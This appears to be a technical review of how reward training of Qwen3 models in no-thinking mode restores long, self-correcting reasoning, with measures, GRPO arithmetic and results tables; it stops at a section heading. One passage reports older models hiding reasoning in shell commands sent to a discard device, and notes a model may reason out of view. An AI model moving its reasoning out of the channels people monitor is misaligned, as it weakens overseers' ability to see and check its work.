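# How reinforcement learning brings long reasoning back under a no-thinking prompt

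## Thinking modes, the prompts that switch them, and training by reward

Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Alibaba released in 2025, has two modes. In thinking mode it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and in no-thinking mode it answers straight away. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained this model on mathematics problems in no-thinking mode only, rewarding correct final answers. They then tested it in the same mode on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and the average response grew from about 2,700 tokens to about 7,200. Words like "wait" and "alternatively", which usually mean that a model is checking or revising its work, increased from about one per response to thirteen.

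Training brought back long, self-correcting reasoning in no-thinking mode, which is meant to leave it out, even though the reward had no term for length and the prompt still carried the no-thinking signal. We call this reversion. Anyone who picks no-thinking mode for quick, cheap answers now pays for more than two and a half times as many tokens. Reversion also makes the accuracy gain harder to interpret. The model could already reason at length in its other mode, so some of the rise from 17% to 43% may come from that existing ability rather than from new mathematical skill.

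### Tokens, chains of thought and the think block

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and the model's own output so far. The model can therefore use any intermediate result it has written down in every later step. Text that works through a problem in this way is called a chain of thought. Models trained for reasoning write very long ones, with checks, abandoned attempts and fresh starts.

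*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) shows a model's answers to one coding problem with and without a thinking phase. Three cards lettered a, b and c lie in some order, and the program must decide whether at most one swap can put them in alphabetical order. The model used 3,326 tokens with thinking and 256 without, and both programs are correct. In the long version, the model finds the shortcut used in the short answer, which is to count the letters out of place, but drops it after miscounting one case and tries every swap instead. Long reasoning raises accuracy on hard problems, but much of it is wasted on easy ones, so people want a way to turn it on and off.

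Reasoning models usually put their chain of thought between an opening and a closing tag. The part between the tags is called the think block. Raschka writes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the tags let an interface find the reasoning and hide it, that any other pair of delimiters would work, and that the same model trained without them would probably score about as well. Models learn to use the tags through training. For example, DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, received a separate reward for putting its reasoning between them.

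In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) also argues, from the user's side, that reasoning is ordinary text and that its location is a learned convention. Ronacher reports that some older models, with thinking disabled, wrote their reasoning into shell commands and sent it to a device that discards its input. Closing the think block removes the usual place for reasoning, but the model can still reason elsewhere in its output.

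### What the no-thinking prompt contains

Before a model sees a user's message, a chat template adds markers that show who is speaking. In Qwen3's thinking mode, the prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model then writes the opening think tag, its reasoning, the closing tag and the answer. In no-thinking mode, the template also adds an empty think block to the prompt, made up of four tokens: the opening tag, a blank line, the closing tag and another blank line. The model then continues from text in which its thinking is already over.

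*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the two rendered prompts and finds that they differ only in the inserted empty block and its whitespace. Researchers routinely train models with this block in the prompt. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, keeps it there during all training and evaluation.

Qwen3 also accepts a "no_think" flag in the user's message. Raschka calls the flag a soft switch and the inserted block a hard one. The term "hard" fits the insertion, because the software always adds the block whatever the user types, but the block doesn't guarantee what the model writes next.

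The device is common. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) already listed eight hybrid or adaptive models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron. Among the newer open models Raschka reviews, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K2.5 switch thinking off with an empty think block, while GLM-5's template uses only a closing tag.

### The NoThinking prompt

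A faked thinking phase works even on a model with no built-in switch. Ma and colleagues showed this in April 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. In their method, called NoThinking, they began the model's response with a think block containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and let the model continue from there.

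With NoThinking, the model did about as well on two theorem-proving benchmarks as it did with real thinking, using less than a third of the tokens. On the other benchmarks, a single NoThinking answer was usually less accurate when neither method had a length limit. When both were limited to about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, NoThinking scored 51.3, against 28.9 for thinking. Unlike on the other benchmarks, the fake think block barely shortened the output on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This looks like an early sign that a model can still write at length after a closed think block.

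Later work quickly adopted the prompt. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reuses it as a baseline, including the sentence inside the thinking block. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the sentence and leaves the block empty, as Qwen3's template does.

Those first successes, in Ma's and Zhang's experiments, came from models that had learned to reason from worked examples. Zhu and Li's survey cites studies in which such models answered directly when prompted to, while models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning often reasoned anyway.

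### How Qwen3 came to have two modes

In Qwen3 the switch is trained in. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the largest models, after the initial training on general text:

1. The model learns from examples of long reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers strengthens that reasoning.
3. "Thinking mode fusion" adds the ability to answer without it.
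4. A broader round of reinforcement learning covers more than 20 kinds of task, and part of its reward goes to following the mode flags.

The fusion stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. For the thinking-mode examples, the Qwen team had the stage-two model answer the stage-one problems again and filtered its responses, so that the new training would not damage the old skill. For the no-thinking examples, the team assembled responses on coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing and other tasks, and put an empty think block in front of each. The team kept the block so that the format would be the same in both modes and developers could prevent thinking by inserting the block themselves. Some examples are conversations with several flags, and there the response follows the last one.

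Instead of going through these stages, Qwen3-8B and the other small models learned from the large ones. They first imitated the large models' outputs in both modes. They then wrote their own responses in one mode or the other, and training moved their token probabilities closer to those of a larger model. The team reports better results this way, with a tenth of the computing time.

Two facts from this history are relevant to reversion. First, the large models learned long reasoning before the short mode, which was then trained into the same weights. Second, the models learned from examples to answer briefly after an empty block, and no component of the network shuts reasoning off when the block is present. Qwen3's "thinking budget" works differently. When the reasoning reaches a set length, software outside the model stops it and inserts an instruction to answer. Further training can weaken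 the learned link between the empty block and a short answer, but it cannot change when the software stops the reasoning.

### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. With a verifiable reward, the score comes from a rule that checks the final answer, either by comparing it with a reference for mathematics or by running tests for code. Zhu and colleagues gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that this kind of reward carries no information about how a failed attempt should change. It also carries none about style, so a correct answer in 300 tokens gets the same reward as one reached after 6,000 tokens of second thoughts.

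Most of the experiments on reversion use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method. For each question the model writes a group of G responses, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of response i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

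A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size. Zhu and colleagues used groups of five. If one response in five is correct, the mean reward is −0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.89, so the correct response gets 1.6 / 0.89, or +1.79. With rewards of ±1 the advantages depend only on how many of the five are correct:

| Correct responses out of five | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
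|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 |

A lone success on a hard question therefore gets an advantage four times as large as a success on a question the model nearly always gets right. When all five responses score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group adds nothing to the update, even if all its responses were wrong.

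GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If a correct response contains a passage in which the model rechecks a step and redoes it, that passage gets the same advantage as the line with the answer, whether or not it helped. GRPO does not identify which parts of a response earned the reward, so over many groups it can only reinforce what is more common in correct responses than in wrong ones.

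Clipping and a KL penalty limit how much training changes the model. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much more than a set ratio in one round of updates. The KL penalty applies over the whole run and grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

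In no-thinking training, the frozen copy reads the same prompt, including the empty block, so the penalty pulls the model towards its old short answers. The strength of this pull depends on the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Zhu and colleagues 0.001, and Zhang and colleagues left the penalty out.

### Who chooses the mode

Training of this kind comes in two settings, and reversion looks different in each.

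In one setup, the prompt fixes the mode. Every training prompt ends with the empty think block, every response in a group starts from it, and the reward depends only on the answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way. The length of a response doesn't affect its reward unless it reaches the limit (about 8,000 tokens in their run) before giving an answer. Judged by its prompts, such a run counts as no-thinking throughout, however the responses change.

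In the other setting, the model chooses whether to think. The prompt ends with an opening think tag. If the first token of the response is a closing tag, the model has chosen no-thinking, and any other token means it has started to think. AdaptThink, the method of Zhang and colleagues, scores each response 1 or 0 for correctness, adds a fixed bonus if the first token is the closing tag, and subtracts the original model's average score on that question. Training therefore favours no-thinking on questions where skipping the think block lowers accuracy by less than the bonus, and thinking on the harder ones.

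This bonus depends on only one token, whereas a length limit or a count of reflection words would depend on the whole response. A response that closes the thinking block immediately and then reasons for several thousand tokens gets the same bonus as one that gives a three-line solution. If the extra reasoning makes the answer correct more often, the longer response scores higher on average.

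## Deciding what counts as not thinking, and measuring a model before training

AdaptThink's bonus sets the loosest test of not thinking: an empty think block. A developer who turned thinking off to save money would apply a stricter test, and one whose software expects a bare number would apply a stricter test still. Anyone who says that a model has stopped thinking, or has started again, needs to say by which standard. Three are in use:

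- Empty block: the think block contains no text.
- Direct solution: the block is empty, and the answer is a short solution that runs forward to its result. The model doesn't check itself, withdraw a step or start over.
- Answer only: the model writes the answer and nothing else.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a response from Qwen3-8B that meets only the empty-block standard. Given a geometry problem from the 2024 AIME in no-thinking mode, the model leaves the think block empty but writes numbered steps in its answer, breaks off with "Wait — this is not correct", and ends with the wrong answer, 51. In thinking mode, it correctly answers 113. Withdrawing a step violates the direct-solution standard, and showing any working violates the answer-only standard. But the prompt also told the model to reason step by step, so only the self-correction is evidence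 that the no-thinking switch failed.

An example from *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two extremes. The task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B writes a few lines of algebra and answers 50, which is a direct solution but not a bare answer.

Reversion here means failing the direct-solution standard, which is also the standard closest to what Qwen3 learned from its no-thinking examples.

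### Length, reflection words and judge models

Token count is easy to measure and determines what an answer costs, but it doesn't explain why the answer is long. Harder problems need longer solutions. In Wang's tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, averaged 703 tokens on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and 1,729 on AIME24 (the 30 AIME problems from 2024). Some models also ramble. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has no thinking mode, averaged 7,154 tokens on AIME24 in one run and 4,635 in another, and it used no reflection words in the second run. After reward training, Zhu's Qwen3-8B averaged about 7,200 tokens on a larger set of AIME problems, close to the average in Llama's longer run, but it solved 43% of its problems, compared with 6% for Llama in that run.

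Counting reflection words comes closer to measuring self-correction, but the count depends on the list. Zhu and colleagues include "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "actually", "no" at the start of a sentence, and "let me" followed by "check", "verify", "think" or any word beginning with "re". That list would match "let me rewrite the equation", where the model checks nothing, and "Let me think about this", which Lei and colleagues use as an example of an opening with no reasoning in it. It would also miss a correction where the model notices that a length has come out negative and fixes the sign without using any word on the list.

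A high count can also come from repetition. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) presents cases from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B in which the sentences with flagged keywords only repeat earlier content. Both models had been trained with a reward for long answers.

The count of reflection words is unstable even for one untrained model. Wang and colleagues give two sets of results for Qwen3-8B in no-thinking mode. The total was 646 reflection words in one set and 113 in the other on MATH500, and 184 and 24 on AIME24. Average length differed much less, at 958 and 1,044 tokens on MATH500 and 4,062 and 4,677 on AIME24. The totals appear to cover ten answers per question, so 646 words on MATH500 is only about 0.13 per answer. A few answers that contain "wait" dozens of times can shift such a total, which is a good reason to also report the share of answers with at least one reflection word.

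A judge model can read the whole answer, but clear labels depend on clear instructions. Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to sort responses into no reasoning, implicit reasoning (an empty think block, with a chain of thought or reflection in the answer) and explicit reasoning (inside the think block). It labelled 92–100% of no-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models as implicit reasoning, which the team took as confirmation that reflection words indicate real reasoning.

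The numbers don't support that interpretation well. The run with 113 reflection words on MATH500 produced at least 500 answers, so at most 113 of them can have contained such a word. The judge found implicit reasoning in 92% of the answers it was given. Unless those were selected for containing reflection words, most of the answers it flagged had none, and it was probably flagging ordinary working.

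*Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then ran the same judge on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a control, and the judge returned "no reasoning" every time. Yet a 703-token answer to a maths problem almost certainly contains working too. The judge therefore separated the two models by a criterion that isn't in its instructions. To detect reversion, a judge needs one label for a worked solution and another for self-correction.

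Zhu and colleagues add two measures, which the next section uses. The think win rate compares a model's answers with those it gives in thinking mode, and the activation shift compares its internal activations with those in thinking mode.

### Measuring answer-only output

Lei and colleagues based their measures on the strictest standard. They split each response into the answer and the visible text before it, and scored that text in three ways.

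The Empty-Thinking Rate is the share of responses with a readable final answer and no other substantive text. Question relevance is a score for how similar the text before the answer is to the question. It is computed with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, and is zero if no text comes before the answer. The Explicit Inference Rate is the share of responses in which a judge model, GPT-5.5, finds at least one step of reasoning that addresses the question, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. The judge is given only the question and the text before the answer. The step can be short or wrong, but a restated question or a bare assertion doesn't count.

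To check these measures, five human annotators reviewed a sample of 600 outputs. Their labels for explicit inference matched the judge's 98.8% of the time on average. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched them 96.7% of the time.

The tests covered six models: Qwen3 at three sizes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. Each answered yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended maths problems, under prompts that ranged from thinking switched on to a strict demand for the final answer without any reasoning. The type of question made a large difference:

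| Type of question | Explicit inference, thinking off | Explicit inference, thinking off plus strict answer-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking disabled, the open-ended figure was 99.9%. Results also varied by subject. On four-option MMLU questions, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 95.5% of humanities questions but only 36.4% of science and mathematics questions.

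Lei and colleagues also rewrote one set of multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B, to rule out difficulty as the explanation for the pattern. In the original form, 10.5% of responses were bare answers. The share rose to 62.5% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. When the model had to produce the value itself, the share fell to zero and accuracy dropped from 77.8% to 52.6%.

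Stopping a model from writing out its working lowers its accuracy on open-ended problems. In the five models that can switch thinking off completely, the strict prompt raised the Empty-Thinking Rate on these problems from near zero to about 40% and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy fell much further when the team started the response with "The answer is" and an open answer box, so that the model had to answer immediately. In the four models that allow this, it dropped from 83.8% to 32.8%. These models evidently do part of the calculation in the text they write.

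One line of arithmetic is enough for an answer to count towards the 99.9% figure, so the figure doesn't mean that DeepSeek-V4-Flash doubts and corrects itself in nearly every answer. On open-ended maths, the Explicit Inference Rate is already at its ceiling before any further training, so it can't rise to show that long reasoning has come back. It can still rise on multiple-choice questions, and it suits products that need bare answers.

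### Leakage before reward training

Reasoning leakage is self-correcting reasoning in a no-thinking answer, whatever its cause. Qwen3 shows some leakage as released, without further training. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which used no reflection words on any of the three benchmarks. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The per-answer figures assume ten answers per question.

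| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tokens | Qwen3-8B without thinking, tokens | Qwen3-8B without thinking, reflection words per answer | Qwen3-8B with thinking, reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 703 | 958 | 0.13 | 16.7 |
| AIME24 | 1,729 | 4,062 | 0.61 | 40.6 |
| GPQA | 775 | 1,365 | 0.31 | 33.4 |

So there is leakage, but it is slight compared with thinking mode. The difference in length is harder to interpret, because Qwen3-8B is a newer and better model and some of its extra tokens may belong to more complete solutions. It solved 24% of AIME24, against 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 also varies, from 59.9% here to about 75% elsewhere in the same paper.

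In a second experiment, the team removed the difference between base models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Base twice, on 80,000 examples each time. One run used only direct answers, and the other used a mixture of thinking and direct answers. On MATH500, the model trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and used no reflection words. The mixed model, run in no-thinking mode, averaged 2,971 tokens and about 13 reflection words. It was also more accurate, at 77.4% against 53.1%. Training used only imitation, so leakage doesn't require a reward. The mixed model was trained on fewer than half as many direct answers, which may account for part of the gap.

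A model can also reason at length when it has no thinking mode for that reasoning to leak from. The Qwen team later released Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as a non-thinking model. In *Path-Lock Expert*'s tests on AIME24, it averaged 9,932 tokens and two reflection words per answer and solved 63% of the problems, close to the accuracy of the original Qwen3-4B with thinking on. It trivially meets the empty-block standard because it has no thinking block. Adding the "no_think" flag to the prompt shortened its answers to an average of 7,950 tokens and lowered accuracy to 57%.

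Evidence from deployed systems is weaker. Ronacher's account of older models writing their reasoning into shell commands comes from one developer's use, not a controlled comparison. It does point to a gap in the measures above, since a count over the final answer would miss anything written in a tool call. In tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mostly gave bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, even when prompted to think step by step. But they warn that the model may still reason out of view before a short answer, so a user has to check the billed tokens too.

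### Long answers with almost no reflection words

One published baseline looks odd. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B in no-thinking mode averaged 12,506 tokens on AIME24, with only 0.17 reflection words per answer. Zhu and colleagues measured the same untrained model at about 3,000 tokens and 2.1 reflection words per answer, on 90 problems that include the AIME24 ones. The answers in *Path-Lock Expert* were therefore about four times as long but had about a twelfth as many reflection words.

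The choice of problems can't explain this. *Path-Lock Expert* reports two other results for Qwen3-4B on AIME24 itself, one with 4,636 tokens and 2.54 reflection words per answer, and the other with 5,022 tokens.

Decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, might explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) used temperature 0.7 for Qwen3's no-thinking mode and sampled only from the most likely tokens (top-p 0.8, top-k 20). *Path-Lock Expert* doesn't state its settings. At low temperatures a model picks its most likely tokens more often, and once it has begun to repeat a passage, the most likely continuation is often another repetition. An answer stuck in this repetition continues until it reaches the token limit.

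A modest number of runaway answers would be enough to raise the overall average to 12,506 tokens. If normal answers averaged 4,636 tokens and runaway answers reached the limit of 32,768, 28% of the answers would have to run away. The accuracies in that row of results correspond to whole numbers of questions (7 of 30, 413 of 500 and 93 of 198), which suggests that the model answered each question once. On AIME24, 28% would then be eight or nine answers.

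Repetition explains the length better than it explains the missing reflection words. If the other 72% of answers had contained 2.54 such words each, the average would be about 1.8. Perhaps a few answers full of "wait" produced most of the 2.54, and a single pass over 30 problems happened to produce no such answers. The published table may also mix runs, because its thinking-mode figures for Qwen3-4B on MATH500, 92.82% and 4,384 tokens, are the same as the 2025 paper's figures for Qwen3-8B.

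The cause remains unproven, but the text doesn't resemble thinking. The same table implies about six reflection words per thousand tokens in thinking mode, but fewer than one per 70,000 in the 12,506-token answers. The same paper also has clearer signs of runaway output. Two models trained from Qwen3-4B-Base average exactly 16,384 tokens on AIME24 in no-thinking mode, with no reflection words, which almost certainly means that every answer hit the limit. Reporting the share of answers that finish would make such cases easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues report a share of 100% for the untrained Qwen3-8B.

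### A baseline to record before training

Measuring a model only after training can't show that training brought long reasoning back, because released models already produce some reasoning under a no-thinking prompt, and every measure changes with the questions and the decoding settings. A comparison of the model before and after training has to use the same questions, token limit and set of measures.

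1. Choose the standard that the no-thinking mode has to meet, and choose questions that leave room for change. Open-ended maths problems outside the training data suit the direct-solution standard. Add multiple-choice questions if bare answers matter.
2. Print the full prompt as the model receives it, and confirm that the empty think block is there.
3. Fix the temperature, top-p, top-k and token limit, and write them down. Set the limit well above the one used in training. A test at Zhu's training limit would have cut off the longest answers and hidden part of the growth.
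4. Sample several answers per question, and do it twice. The gap between the two samples shows how far the numbers move without any training. Zhu's untrained Qwen3-8B scored 17.2% and 18.9% in two such samples, with 1.3 and 1.6 reflection words per answer. The 13 words after training lie far outside that range.
5. For every answer, record whether it is correct, its length, whether it finished, its reflection words from a fixed list, and how much of the text is repeated. Include any text in tool calls. Report medians beside averages.
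6. Give a judge model a random sample of the answers, with separate labels for a bare answer, a worked solution, self-correction and repetition. Check some of its labels by hand.
7. Run the untrained model in thinking mode on the same questions, to see how far the no-thinking answers could move. For the three Qwen3 models in Zhu's tests, thinking mode meant 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and 120 to 130 reflection words per answer.
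8. Repeat all of this on the trained model, and at several points during training if possible. Keep the original weights, because tests of where an accuracy gain came from need both models.

If length, reflection words and the judge's self-correction labels all increase while the answers still finish, long reasoning has come back. If answers get longer but often fail to finish, and self-correction changes little, the model is probably stuck in loops. If answers get longer and more accurate without more self-correction, the model may only be writing fuller solutions. These use more tokens but still meet the direct-solution standard if they stay reasonably short.

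## Training under a fixed no-thinking prompt: why long reasoning returns

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO-Math-17k, a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Every training prompt included the empty think block.

At each training step, the model answered 256 questions five times each. The team froze the original weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to every linear layer. Most of the 8B results below come from the checkpoint after 67 steps, or about one pass through the questions.

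### What changed in the answers

Before and after training, each model answered the 90 AIME problems twice in no-thinking mode.

| Model | Tokens, before → after | Reflection words, before → after | Accuracy in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 43% |

Accuracy rose at all three model sizes. The 8B model went from 17% to 43%, and a larger test with eight answers per problem gave nearly the same result (18.9% to 43.1%). Training closed a little under half of the gap to thinking mode, using less than half of thinking mode's 16,000 to 18,000 tokens.

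Longer answers contain more reflection words even if the style stays the same, so it helps to measure reflection words per thousand tokens. At 8B, this rate rose from about 0.5 to 1.8, which means the style itself had changed. At 1.7B, it rose only from 0.5 to 0.7, and about half of the extra reflection words can be explained by length alone. The rate in thinking mode is about seven, so by this measure reversion was partial at 8B and slight at 1.7B.

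The 8B model's answers grew the most, even though its run had the tightest length limit. Late in that run, up to 14% of its training responses hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens. The two smaller models had a limit of 16,000 tokens, and at most 3% of their responses reached it. With a higher limit, the 8B model might well have written even longer answers.

### The think win rate

Reflection words are a crude sign of thinking, so Zhu and colleagues also used the original model as a measuring instrument. They gave it a finished response twice, once after the thinking-mode prompt and once after the no-thinking prompt, and recorded how probable it found each token. A response that looks like thinking should be more probable after the thinking-mode prompt. The score of a response y is the average difference per token:

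LLR(y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t [log π₀(y_t | p_T, y_<t) − log π₀(y_t | p_N, y_<t)]

Here π₀ is the original model, |y| is the number of tokens in the response, y_t is its t-th token and y_<t is everything before that token. The prompt p_T ends with an opening think tag, and p_N ends with the empty think block.

The think win rate compares these scores with those of the original model's own no-thinking responses. It is the probability that a randomly drawn response y from the set under test has a higher score than a randomly drawn original response y′, with ties counting half:

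TWR = P(LLR(y) > LLR(y′)) + ½ P(LLR(y) = LLR(y′))

The untrained model's win rate is 50% by definition, and text from inside its think blocks scores 100%. After training, the win rate was 94% for the 8B model, 86% for the 4B model and 84% for the 1.7B model.

The win rate counts how often one score beats another and ignores the margin, so 94% doesn't mean that the answers had moved 94% of the way to thinking mode. The margins are also small. At 8B, even real thinking text differs from no-thinking answers by only about 0.08 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). This explains how the 1.7B model can reach 84% with only two more reflection words per answer.

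The score also has a weakness that matters for small differences. It includes the first token, where the modes differ enormously, and divides by length, so the first token counts for less in a longer response. If an ordinary no-thinking opening lost 17 nats under the thinking prompt, we estimate that growing from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens would raise the score by about 0.004 with no change in style. That is small compared with 0.08, and leaving out the first token would avoid the problem.

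### The activation shift α

The third measure looks inside the network. As a model reads text, each layer passes on a vector of numbers, its activations, for every token. Zhu and colleagues took the original model's no-thinking answers to the AIME problems as a fixed text and averaged the activations at the middle layer over all its tokens. They did this for the original model under both prompts and for the trained model under the no-thinking prompt. Writing h̄(π, p, y) for the average when model π reads text y after prompt p, they defined:

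v = h̄(π₀, p_T, y) − h̄(π₀, p_N, y)

δ_k = h̄(π_k, p_N, y) − h̄(π₀, p_N, y)

α_k = ⟨δ_k, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

The think direction v represents the effect of changing the prompt on the original model, and δ_k represents the effect of k training steps with the prompt unchanged. The shift α is the component of δ_k along v, as a fraction of v's length. It is 0 if training did not move the model along v, and 1 if training moved it as far in that direction as switching the prompt would.

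After training, α was 0.56 for the 8B model, 0.40 for the 4B model and 0.21 for the 1.7B model. All the models read the same text, so the shift can't be a by-product of longer answers or more frequent use of "wait". Estimating the direction on half of the problems and the shift on the other half changed α by at most 0.01.

At 8B, the activations moved 0.58 of v's length along the think direction and the same distance at right angles to it. The cosine between the whole change and the think direction was 0.70, up from 0.54 after five steps. Two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the alignment is far beyond chance. But much of the change lies outside the think direction, and α can't be used to identify that part. Measuring α also can't establish whether the extra correct answers depend on the shift, which requires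 interventions such as patching and steering.

### A second set of runs, and a second model family

In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B separately, again with GRPO, no-thinking prompts and problems from the DAPO collection. They also included MiniCPM4.1-8B, a switchable model from another developer. They tested on 120 competition problems, generating 16 answers to each. Their list of reasoning markers is broader than Zhu's and includes words like "since" and "likely", so the rates below aren't comparable with those above.

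| Model and condition | Accuracy | Tokens | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no-thinking, untrained | 17.8% | 4,268 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, no-thinking, trained | 47.2% | 9,293 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking, untrained | 55.7% | 17,782 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, no-thinking, untrained | 16.0% | 4,069 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, no-thinking, trained | 44.5% | 8,912 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking, untrained | 54.4% | 17,552 | 18.4 |
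| MiniCPM4.1-8B, no-thinking, untrained | 18.0% | 10,268 | 3.8 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, no-thinking, trained | 43.6% | 8,812 | 7.3 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, thinking, untrained | 58.4% | 31,430 | 10.6 |

In the MiniCPM run, no-thinking answers got shorter during training while their rate of reasoning markers nearly doubled, so a check based only on length would miss the increase in reasoning. Before training, 31.7% of these answers were stuck in repetition, compared with only 1.6% afterwards. The loops had inflated the starting length, which hid the growth of real reasoning.

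Liu and Honavar also measured how far each mode moved during training. In Qwen3-8B after 500 steps, the average no-thinking activations had moved 66% of the original distance between the modes, and the average thinking activations only 10%. Unlike Zhu's α, this measure averages over whatever text each model wrote, so part of the 66% reflects the changed text. Still, if training had simply made the model better at mathematics in both modes, thinking mode would probably have moved more.

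### What the advantages favour

The reward does not depend on style, so any push towards longer reasoning must come from a difference between correct and wrong responses. GRPO's arithmetic determines how much weight that difference gets.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the advantage as √((G − k)/k) for each correct response and −√(k/(G − k)) for each wrong one, where k of the G responses are correct. With one correct response in five, the advantages are +2 and −0.5. Zhu's values for the same case, +1.79 and −0.45, are smaller only because Zhu's team divided the sum of squared deviations by four instead of five.

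The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all the responses to a question contain the same amount of self-correction, the upward and downward pushes on it roughly cancel, however hard the question is. The remaining push comes from differences between the correct and wrong responses in the group.

To measure this contrast, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses from the original 8B model for each of 256 training questions and split them into groups of five. Of the 1,024 groups, 598 contained both correct and wrong responses. In the table, the think win rate compares responses with all 5,120 in the sample, so 50% is typical. We calculated the last column ourselves.

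| Correct responses in the group | Think win rate, correct ones | Think win rate, wrong ones | Difference | Sum of the positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 51.9% | 5.9 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 54.3% | 52.2% | 2.1 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 45.2% | 1.6 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 40.5% | 38.0% | 2.5 | 1.79 |

Down each column, correct responses with large advantages are more thinking-like than correct responses with small ones, and mildly penalized wrong responses are more thinking-like than heavily penalized ones. But the number of correct responses in a group determines the advantage, and a group with only one usually belongs to a hard question, where the model writes in a more thinking-like way whether it succeeds or not. Zhu and colleagues call this an association across groups.

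We doubt that this first pattern contributes much to reversion. A lone success gets four times the advantage of a success on an easy question, but the easy question has four successes, so the total positive weight is the same for both groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a similar symmetry for large groups. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, GRPO gives a small improvement on that question a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and 2.5 at both 0.2 and 0.8. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to easy questions as well as hard ones, and responses to easy questions are the least thinking-like.

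The comparison along each row is closer to what training uses, because it compares correct and wrong responses from similar groups. Correct responses have the higher win rate in all four rows. The preference is weak: when responses within individual groups are ranked from least to most thinking-like, the correct ones are on average 3.0 percentile points above the wrong ones. The difference is largest where only one response in five succeeds, which fits the idea that rechecking a step is most useful on hard problems.

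### Averaging over tokens

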